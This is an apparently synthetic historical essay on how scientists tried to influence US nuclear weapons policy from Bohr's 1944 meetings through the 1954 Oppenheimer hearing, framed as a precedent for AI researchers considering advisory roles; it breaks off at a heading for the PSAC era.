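# Scientists in nuclear and security policy as a precedent for AI researchers

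## How scientists enter weapons policy, and why AI researchers study them

An AI researcher considering a government or advisory post will want to know how such posts helped or harmed earlier scientists. The longest record comes from nuclear weapons. From 1944 onward, scientists who had built the bomb or understood it tried to influence American and Soviet policy on it. Some advised presidents in secret or took jobs in the Pentagon, while others argued in magazines and before Congress. A few saw policy change in the direction they wanted, and several lost their security clearances or the trust of their colleagues.

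Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear record for lessons about governing AI. The scientists themselves have also drawn interest. Matias (2026) looks to Cold War science advisers for guidance on technology policy today in *Strange Stability*, an essay on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name.

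### Routes into policy

An outside adviser keeps a job at a university, laboratory or company and travels to Washington for a few days at a time. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had eighteen such members, who served four-year terms and met for two days each month. Several hundred more scientists sat on its specialized panels, according to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* in *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel.

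Officials seldom need such people for information, since their own staff and contractors supply plenty. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), a chapter of the same book, Primack and von Hippel argued that officials need them because bureaucracies filter information. A report passes through several ranks on its way up, and an official at each rank can delete from it. An outsider with a secure position elsewhere can tell the person at the top what the subordinates left out. Officials also had self-interested motives. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said he used recommendations from the National Academy of Sciences to protect himself against other bureaucrats and politicians.

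Officials also tended to pick advisers who shared their politics. The researcher Anne Cahn studied advisers on anti-ballistic missiles (ABM), which were meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. With very few exceptions, White House advisers favored deployment only if they also advised the Pentagon, and Pentagon advisers opposed it only if they also advised the White House. Officials may have selected like-minded scientists, or scientists may have come to think like the officials they served, and Cahn's finding fits both explanations equally well.

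Scientists who become full-time officials gain authority but give up an outsider's distance and are expected to be loyal in public. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering (DDR&E), the Pentagon's top technical post from 1958, ranked just below the deputy secretary of defense, administered the department's research and coordinated its advanced weapons programs. Neal Lane, a former presidential science adviser, wrote in Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* that advisers publicly support the president's policies even when they disagree with them, but need not make misleading statements about science.

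In a commissioned study, a group of scientists studies one defined question, delivers a report and moves on. The client may be a government department or Congress, and a scientific society may also start its own study. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, gives an example of each. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who study defense problems for the government, examined a nuclear test ban in 1995. Gronlund says its study had a large effect on President Clinton's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The physicist Ashton Carter wrote a 1984 report on space-based missile defense for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served Congress. The American Physical Society published its own study of laser weapons and similar devices in 1987.

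Some scientists enter weapons policy as public critics, without an invitation and usually without access to secrets. In 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against atmospheric nuclear testing. Von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer* that a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Pauling three years later and asked whether Communists had helped with the petition.

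One career can include several of these roles. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe were senior government advisers when they published an article in *Scientific American* in March 1968 on the many ways an attacker could defeat the planned ABM system. Their article reached members of Congress who were already hearing from suburban voters angry about nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Von Hippel concludes from this and similar cases that scientists have been able to change nuclear policy when the public was interested. He took part in some of the efforts he describes, but he credits voters as well as scientists.

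### How classified advice works

Weapons advisers usually first need a security clearance, which makes them eligible to see classified information. To see specific information, they must also have a "need to know" it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Two advisers with the same clearance may therefore see different evidence, and may not realize what they are missing.

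When the government revokes a scientist's security clearance, the scientist may also lose their job. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials. She said they had politicized or leaked intelligence. One of the 37 was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who had been its first chief responsible AI officer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Vinh Nguyen*. The agency's acting director pleaded for him, but Gabbard refused, according to New York Times reporting relayed in WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025). Barnes and Haberman, writing for the New York Times News Service, reported that at least three serving officials with reputations for nonpartisan work, including Nguyen, lost their jobs as well as their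 clearances.

Once inside, advisers answer questions that others have chosen. An agency that wanted a JASON study placed a "task order", in effect a small contract for that study, under a larger Pentagon contract, as Aftergood (2019) described in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Federal law gives officials similar control over advisory committees in general. Under the U.S. Code's chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), which carries forward an act of 1972, a committee may meet only when a designated federal employee calls or approves the meeting. That employee must attend, may adjourn the meeting, and approves the agenda unless the committee advises the president. Meetings are open by default, but the president or an agency head can close them on grounds set out in law. Committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency are exempt from all of these rules.

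The way a question is framed can largely determine the answer. In 1945 a committee under Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked four physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether any demonstration of the atomic bomb could bring about Japan's surrender as effectively as an attack on its cities. They replied that they could propose none. Von Hippel points out that the question left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise nuclear attack, which was the chief worry of the scientists who had urged a demonstration. *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising* (Beckler, 1991) recommends that advisers be free to propose a different question, but only with the consent of the official they serve.

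In practice, the sponsor controls whether a finished report is released, and it can withhold unclassified work as well as secret work. According to Aftergood, the Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 JASON report on measuring crop production, and its lawyers cited a legal privilege for internal deliberation. In an earlier case, a PSAC panel wrote in a report on the safety of underground nuclear tests that the public should not have to accept risks from purely internal government decisions when officials could disclose the information without harming national security. The government withheld that report for a year, until the Senate Foreign Relations Committee forced its release in 1969. Most PSAC reports dealt with military matters and were still secret in 1974, which makes it hard to judge how often the government followed the committee's advice.

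Under the U.S. Code, advisory committees only advise and officials decide, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. Writers on the subject accept this but disagree about how much judgment an adviser may put into the advice. Beckler would have scientists estimate the probability of detecting an underground nuclear test and leave others to decide how high it must be to protect the country. He calls it "a dangerous proposition" that the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had a right, or even a duty, to recommend against the hydrogen bomb. Primack and von Hippel answer in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that nobody has managed to separate technical estimates from policy judgments. They argue that the evidence is never complete, that waiting for better evidence is itself a decision, and that only somebody who knows the evidence well can estimate the risk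 that comes from the gaps.

They disagree more sharply about whether an adviser may speak out. Beckler holds that nobody can in good faith serve an official and "go public" without consent, and that an adviser who cannot accept this should resign first. Otherwise, he warns, officials will stop asking for outside advice. Primack and von Hippel take the opposite view in *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974). They argue that officials had learned to use advisers to mislead Congress and the public, so an adviser has to work out whether the invitation is to advise or to "legitimize". They reject the comparison with a lawyer who keeps a client's confidences, because one side in the dispute has hired nearly all the advisers.

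They acknowledge that an adviser who goes public may lose all future access and may be replaced by a "yes man". But they think advisers overestimate how much influence they will gain by staying silent. Advisers know from experience how hard the present fight is and imagine that the next one will be easier, so they never use the goodwill they have built up. The observation is shrewd, but it is not a measured result. In the cases they studied, advisers took the initiative in warning the public only twice, and Garwin was involved both times.

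The ABM article, one of those two warnings, shows how unclear the rules were in practice. It grew out of a talk in December 1967. Bethe recalled spending the ten days before the talk on the telephone, urging Defense officials to clear the text, until John Foster, then Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gave up a Saturday golf date to clear it himself. Garwin remembered submitting his talk to Foster "for comment, not clearance."

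### Influence, access, co-optation and credibility cost

People use these words loosely in arguments about scientists and the state, and each needs a meaning that somebody could check against the evidence.

A scientist has influenced a decision if it would probably have been different without them. The evidence is a dated decision that departs from the course officials were already on, together with a memo, a vote or a first-hand account that ties the change to the scientist's work. A PSAC report on pesticides, from outside the weapons field, shows why this test needs care. By the time President Kennedy released the report in May 1963, he had asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations. But while the panel was still at work, the Department of Agriculture sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, over the panel's vigorous objections. In their chapter,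 Primack and von Hippel also give much of the credit to Rachel Carson, who held no advisory post but whose *Silent Spring* had prompted the review.

Access means being able to advise a decision-maker directly and see the secret information behind the decision. The evidence for it is a current clearance, plus either a meeting with the decision-maker or a paper that demonstrably reached them. Scientific rank does not guarantee access. The physicist Leo Szilard was prominent in the wartime bomb project from the start but never gained real standing with the government, and his petition to President Truman may never have arrived, according to a forum post on *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. Scientists who do have access may still lack influence. Niels Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to argue for early talks with Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea.

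Co-optation occurs when an institution gains a critic's skill, silence or good name without changing its course. The term owes much to the sociologist Philip Selznick and his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*, and *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) examines its later use in the study of organizations. One visible sign of co-optation is that officials defend a program by citing the participation of a scientist whose advice did not change it. In 1985 the office that ran the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program, was unusually frank about the value of academic names. Gronlund reports that the office, which was giving grants to university researchers, declared that "this office is trying to sell something to Congress".

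Wilson argues more broadly, in an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that the scientists who founded arms control represented weapons contractors and other national security institutions, and always favored more research on better weapons. In his view, they ended up serving forces they claimed to oppose, sometimes without realizing it. But a scientist who sincerely believed in deterrence would have given much the same advice, so we can't tell from an affiliation alone whether a scientist was co-opted or already agreed. A scientist who objected before joining, stopped objecting afterward, and got nothing in return would be stronger evidence of co-optation.

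Credibility cost is trust lost with officials, colleagues or the public because of a policy role, an employer or a public stand. It shows when people stop relying on a scientist, as when an agency revokes a clearance, a president lets an appointment lapse, or colleagues publicly rebuke the scientist. These groups can make conflicting demands. Mervis writes in *Mr. President, What About...?* that presidential advisers must keep their advice confidential for it to be useful, but their authority comes from public acceptance of their expertise. Physicists praised John Marburger's appointment as science adviser in 2001, but he then had a difficult relationship with many scientists as the Bush administration adopted policies they disliked. Pauling's stand against nuclear testing brought him a Senate subpoena and, in 1963, the Nobel Peace Prize.

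### The main American institutions

- **Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), 1947–1975:** the civilian agency that ran US nuclear weapons research and production.
- **President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), 1957–1973:** the White House panel of outside scientists.
- **JASON, since 1960:** a self-selecting group of mostly academic scientists who study defense problems for the government.
- **Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1972–1995:** the technical office that served Congress.

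## The atomic scientists, from the Manhattan Project to the Oppenheimer hearing, 1944 to 1954

Between 1944 and 1950, the scientists who built the first atomic bombs made six serious attempts to change American policy on nuclear weapons. They approached heads of government in private, wrote a secret report, signed a petition, lobbied Congress, helped draft a plan for the United Nations, and advised against the hydrogen bomb. Their one clear success was in lobbying Congress, the first of these campaigns they could conduct in public.

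### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in England how far the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, had advanced. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and a nuclear arms race to follow. He therefore wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin before the bomb was finished, while an offer of joint control could still be seen as friendly. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes part of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944, in which he warned that without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh "any temporary advantage, however great".

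Bohr held no post from which to give such advice, so he relied on admirers. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British bomb project, and the US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter took up his cause. Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described the resulting meetings in a 1964 article in The New York Review of Books. When Bohr met Churchill in the spring of 1944, the prime minister bickered with his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Roosevelt listened to him at length in August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

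Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a short note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. In the note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

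By Oppenheimer's account, Bohr wanted to approach Stalin privately before telling the world, and to tell the world only if that approach went well. Three days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, whether Bohr was trustworthy. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Bush and Cherwell both spoke up for Bohr. But Bush misunderstood Bohr's ideas, summarizing them as immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by the Americans and the British. The last of these was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) reports that he and General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed the next day that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

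Despite their confidence, Bohr had no further communication with the president, and he tried without success to see Secretary of War Stimson. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park note. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to the State Department's edition of Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

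It is unclear whether an early approach to Stalin would have worked. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope on that score". Von Hippel notes that Stalin had already started a bomb program in 1943 in response to intelligence about the Western one. Stalin therefore knew part of the secret Churchill was guarding and had already entered the race Bohr hoped to prevent.

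### The Franck Report and the scientific panel, June 1945

Bohr's concerns had spread among his colleagues, and scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago took them up in the last months of the war. By then the government had largely decided to use the bomb. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) places the Chicago scientists' study just after Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, told them of this conclusion.

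James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate who had served in Germany's poison-gas program in the First World War, chaired a committee of seven. The others were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. They finished their secret report on June 11. Some later accounts confuse it with the petition that Szilard circulated in July, which had about ten times as many signers and made a different argument.

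Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned mostly about strategy. An early, unannounced attack on Japan looked like a mistake to them whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If nations could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that the agreement needed. If they could not, the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead.

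They preferred to demonstrate the bomb before representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out attacking Japan afterward, if the United Nations and the American public approved. They also guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

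The committee reasoned that a demonstration was wise only if agreement with Moscow was likely, but its seven scientists in Chicago had no better information about that than Stimson did. They were also asking him to weigh a future arms race against the lives of American soldiers in a war still going on. Compton himself made this objection in the letter he sent to Washington with the report.

Stimson's committee referred the matter to its scientific panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer. The panel answered on June 16 in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, but sided with those who wanted military use, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative". In the next paragraph they wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political,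 social and military problems raised by the bomb. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had assumed that an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so.

The panel did depart from the government's course in one proposal, recommending that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their suggestions on cooperation. This led the Interim Committee to change its recommendation, and on June 21 it agreed that talks should begin at the Potsdam conference in July. The proposal had little effect on what Truman did there. He sent his interpreter away and remarked to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer wrote in his 1964 article that this "was carrying casualness rather far".

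Manhattan Project officials disliked the Franck Report enough to censor it. In early 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify it, and the army demanded eight changes, some to purely political passages. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered a sentence that the censor had both inked and typed over. In that sentence, the committee worried that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

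### Szilard's petition, July 1945

Szilard was the first to conceive of a nuclear chain reaction, and he drafted the 1939 letter from Einstein that alerted Roosevelt to the bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it to Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition. His first version opposed any use of the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), and he softened it over several drafts to win more signatures.

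The final text of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated July 17, the day after the first nuclear test. Szilard conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare", but asked Truman not to order them unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, "knowing these terms has refused to surrender". He also warned that the first nation to use the bomb might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

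Published counts of the signatures on the Szilard petition range from 67 to 70. Gene Dannen's transcription names 70 people, Gronlund counts 69, both including Szilard, and Szilard's own copy bore 68 names. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who had signed a companion petition as a young researcher at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, examined the file in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he found 67 signers of the Chicago text, 18 of a version dated July 13 and at least 67 of the Oak Ridge petition, or about 152 in all. That total combines different requests, since the Oak Ridge signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction".

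The petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who had received it there, recalled that Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it by saying that scientists had no business exerting political pressure. Historians differ on whether Teller had ever disagreed with Oppenheimer about this.

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the signed sheets to Compton. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who sent them to Groves on July 25, the day the War Department issued the order to bomb Japan. Groves delivered the papers to Stimson's office on August 1, five days before Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file. Truman never saw them. The usual explanation is that Stimson was away in Europe, but Gest notes that he had returned on July 30.

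In a memorandum of May 1946, R. Gordon Arneson, the army captain who kept the Interim Committee's records, gave the official reasons for not forwarding the petition. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, and that the scientists had been given "adequate opportunity to express their views" through the scientific panel. Officials were thus using the panel's four members as a reason not to forward other scientists' views. The panel gave officials the appearance of having consulted scientists, which comes close to co-optation, although its members had told the committee that scientists disagreed. Arneson also misdescribed the petition, as Bush had misdescribed Bohr's plan. He wrote that its signers opposed any use of the bomb in the war.

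Nichols told Groves that the collected papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". He relied on a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that Compton had requested. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most militarily effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
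| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols later added the first two rows together and announced that 61 percent favored using the bomb "in a military setting". In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows together and found that 72 percent favored a demonstration first. Nobody had defined "military demonstration" for the 69 scientists in the second row, so which total is right depends on what they understood it to mean.

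The petition might not have changed Truman's decision even if he had read it. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, who had sat on the Interim Committee, also opposed using the bomb without warning. He met with Truman and argued that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary, but the plans did not change. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and rejected it. By August 6, the Allies had published surrender terms at Potsdam, though without mentioning the bomb, and Japan had not accepted them. Truman could therefore have claimed to have met the petition's first condition, at least in part. Szilard said in 1960 that he had never thought the petition likely to change events and had wanted the scientists' objection on record. The government kept the petition classified until 1958.

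On July 4, before the final version of Szilard's petition existed, Groves wrote to Cherwell looking for facts about Szilard's security record (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*), but he never found grounds to punish Szilard. The signers were more vulnerable. Two lists in the same archive, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date each left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that few signers continued in weapons work; some could not get a clearance and others did not want one. Dissent did not always end a career. Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1961.

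### The May-Johnson bill and civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could talk about the bomb in public, and people wanted to hear from them. They first opposed a bill on the postwar control of atomic energy, which the War Department had drafted and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The bill would have allowed active military officers to run the agency it created, and younger scientists feared that it would subject even university research to military secrecy.

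Three of the scientists' own leaders, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. They had advised the War Department throughout the war and trusted the officials they dealt with. They worried that delay would leave the laboratories without money or direction and hold up talks on international control. Younger scientists had lived under the army's security rules without access to those officials and saw less reason to trust them.

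Groups had already formed at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They sent representatives to Washington, and within a month had opened a small office staffed by volunteers and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. Von Hippel writes that members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. The scientists knew things about the bomb that almost nobody in Congress knew, and they had no employer's program to defend. They also arrived while the issue was still open, since senators resented May's attempt to rush the bill through after a single day of hearings and White House staff also had doubts.

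By the end of 1945 the bill had stalled. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. The physicist Edward Condon was the committee's scientific adviser. Rabinowitch wanted the Franck Report released that winter as part of the campaign for McMahon's bill. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the AEC took over from the army in January 1947.

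This episode meets the test for influence better than any other of the decade. The War Department's bill had the support of a House committee and the most famous physicists in the country, but it failed after the younger scientists mobilized against it. They still won less than they had hoped, because the new law gave the military a formal liaison committee and placed nearly all information about nuclear weapons under strict secrecy, including information that private researchers might discover themselves.

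Their influence then faded quickly. Public interest declined, and most of the scientists went back to research and teaching. Some had turned to aims that no American official could deliver, such as world government. An article in Inkstick recounts how four Oak Ridge scientists wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, about founding one, and received more than 100 replies. After the Soviet test of 1949 and the 1950 confession of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed bomb designs to Moscow from Los Alamos, the FBI closely watched scientists who favored arms control. The federation declined and did not recover until 1970.

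### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, 1946

The scientific panel had meanwhile moved toward Bohr's view. Eleven days after Hiroshima, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told Stimson in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* that they saw no adequate military defense against atomic weapons. They wrote that the nation's safety could rest "only on making future wars impossible".

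Oppenheimer soon had a chance to turn that into a plan. In early 1946 Byrnes, now secretary of state, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his undersecretary, to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. The committee took on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the panel's only nuclear physicist and taught the others the subject.

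The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded that a ban on the bomb enforced only by inspection would fail, because a plant making reactor fuel could be switched to making weapons. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to nations and private researchers. This would make inspection simpler, because any country found running a dangerous plant on its own would already be in violation. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee agreed with its consultants that merely outlawing bombs "offers little hope" of security. The committee also acknowledged that the United States would have to disclose information other countries lacked.

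Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added "condign punishment" for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the veto clause would guarantee a Soviet refusal, but Baruch thought a treaty without sure penalties was worthless. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that nations first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. Negotiations had effectively failed by the end of 1946.

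Here a scientist had shaped an official American position, which none of the 1945 petitioners managed, but a political appointee rewrote it within three months. The changes probably were not what prevented a treaty, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and was unlikely to accept foreign owners of Soviet uranium mines under either version. Bohr was dissatisfied with the original plan too, because it did not put openness at the center.

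### The advice against the hydrogen bomb, October 1949

The 1946 act gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, and Oppenheimer became its chairman. Szilard had lacked this kind of access. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should start a crash program to build the "super", a hydrogen bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

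Eight members met from October 28 to 30. In their report, they recommended producing more nuclear material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. But all eight opposed an all-out effort to build it. They argued that such a bomb had no upper limit on its power, that few military targets were large enough to need one, and that it therefore carried the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb did.

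They divided over how absolute the refusal should be:

- **The majority** (James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley and Oppenheimer) wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". If the Soviet Union built one and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. By holding back, the United States could set an example and place some limit on the totality of war.
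- **The minority** (Fermi and I. I. Rabi) used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to an invitation to other nations to make the same pledge, and thought that the major powers could detect a violation by its test explosion.

Seaborg, the ninth member, was abroad. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

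Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb since 1942, and Lawrence made the opposite case to different people. They argued that Soviet physicists would surely try to build the weapon, that it was probably feasible, and that the United States must not come second. In October Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez visited AEC officials and McMahon, who now chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner and former banker, was already pressing for the bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff soon said it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have it. The political scientist Robert Gilpin later described the dispute as one between schools of thought on how far to rely on nuclear arms to contain Soviet power.

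The AEC's commissioners followed the committee's advice, voting three to two against a crash program. The advice then went to a group of three that Truman had named: Acheson (now secretary of state), Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal (now AEC chairman). Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but could not follow his argument. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked Arneson, who by then worked for him. Only Lilienthal still had misgivings when the three met Truman on January 31, 1950. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ordered the AEC to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb".

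The committee failed even though it had more access than any earlier group of scientists. Teller's side got what it wanted, but Truman would probably have made the same decision without any lobbying by physicists, because the Joint Chiefs, McMahon and Johnson were all in favor.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Teller's 1949 design did not work, and the program succeeded only after he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951. Oppenheimer found the new approach "technically so sweet" that he stopped resisting. The United States exploded a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account undercuts the majority's hope of leading by example. Herbert York, a physicist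 who had worked on the American bomb, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited anyway, because its atomic arsenal would have protected it until it caught up with any Soviet lead. If York was right, following the majority's advice would have carried limited risk, even if it did not stop the weapon from being built.

### The Oppenheimer hearing, 1954

The first consequence of this advice was that Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge when their terms on the advisory committee ran out in 1952. Oppenheimer stayed on as a consultant, with a clearance that ran to the end of June 1954.

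In November 1953 William Borden, who had directed the staff of McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while the government investigated. Strauss, now chairman of the AEC and a personal enemy, offered to let him resign, but he refused. The letter of charges was signed by Nichols, the AEC's general manager, who had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945.

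Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. Security officers had known about these ties when they cleared him. The most serious charge was that he had lied to those officers in 1943 about an approach his friend Haakon Chevalier had made on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The final charge, unlike the others, treated his advice as a reason to distrust him. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and had departed from his "proper role as an adviser" by circulating the committee's statements at Los Alamos to turn scientists there against the project.

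A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Even with the secret passages cut, the transcript runs to about 690,000 words (Wellerstein, 2015, *Oppenheimer, Unredacted*). The AEC's lawyer could use FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see because they had no clearance. Oppenheimer did himself great harm with his testimony on the Chevalier affair. He admitted that he had invented much of his 1943 story, and when the AEC's lawyer asked why, he replied, "Because I was an idiot."

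Many eminent scientists testified for Oppenheimer. Rabi pointed out that the government could have just stopped consulting him: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Bush objected that no board should decide whether a man could serve his country on the ground that he had "expressed strong opinions". Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but had often found his actions confused and complicated. He said he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Asked about the clearance, he said that on grounds of wisdom and judgment since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it.

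The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but called his conduct in the hydrogen-bomb program "sufficiently disturbing as to raise a doubt". Ward Evans, a chemist and the board's only scientist, dissented. On June 29, the day before Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired, the AEC's commissioners upheld the result four to one. The majority dropped the hydrogen-bomb charge and relied on his associations and on "fundamental defects in his 'character'". Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had used a flawed process that broke the agency's own rules.

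Teller's standing among physicists fell sharply. Old colleagues at Los Alamos refused to shake his hand that summer, and many never forgave him, but his standing rose with the air force and conservative politicians.

The effect on other advisers is harder to measure, because people who decide to keep quiet seldom leave a record of it. Advising against the hydrogen bomb did not by itself disqualify a scientist. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil in writing, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee and served until 1956. Oppenheimer was vulnerable because he also had a left-wing past, was proven to have lied to security officers, and had an enemy at the head of the AEC. Advisers with histories like his had reason to be afraid. Condon, who had guided McMahon's committee in the fight for civilian control, won back his clearance in July 1954 after years of investigations.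 The navy suspended it again in October, and he resigned as research director of Corning Glass Works.

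## Presidential science advisers and PSAC, 1957 to 1973

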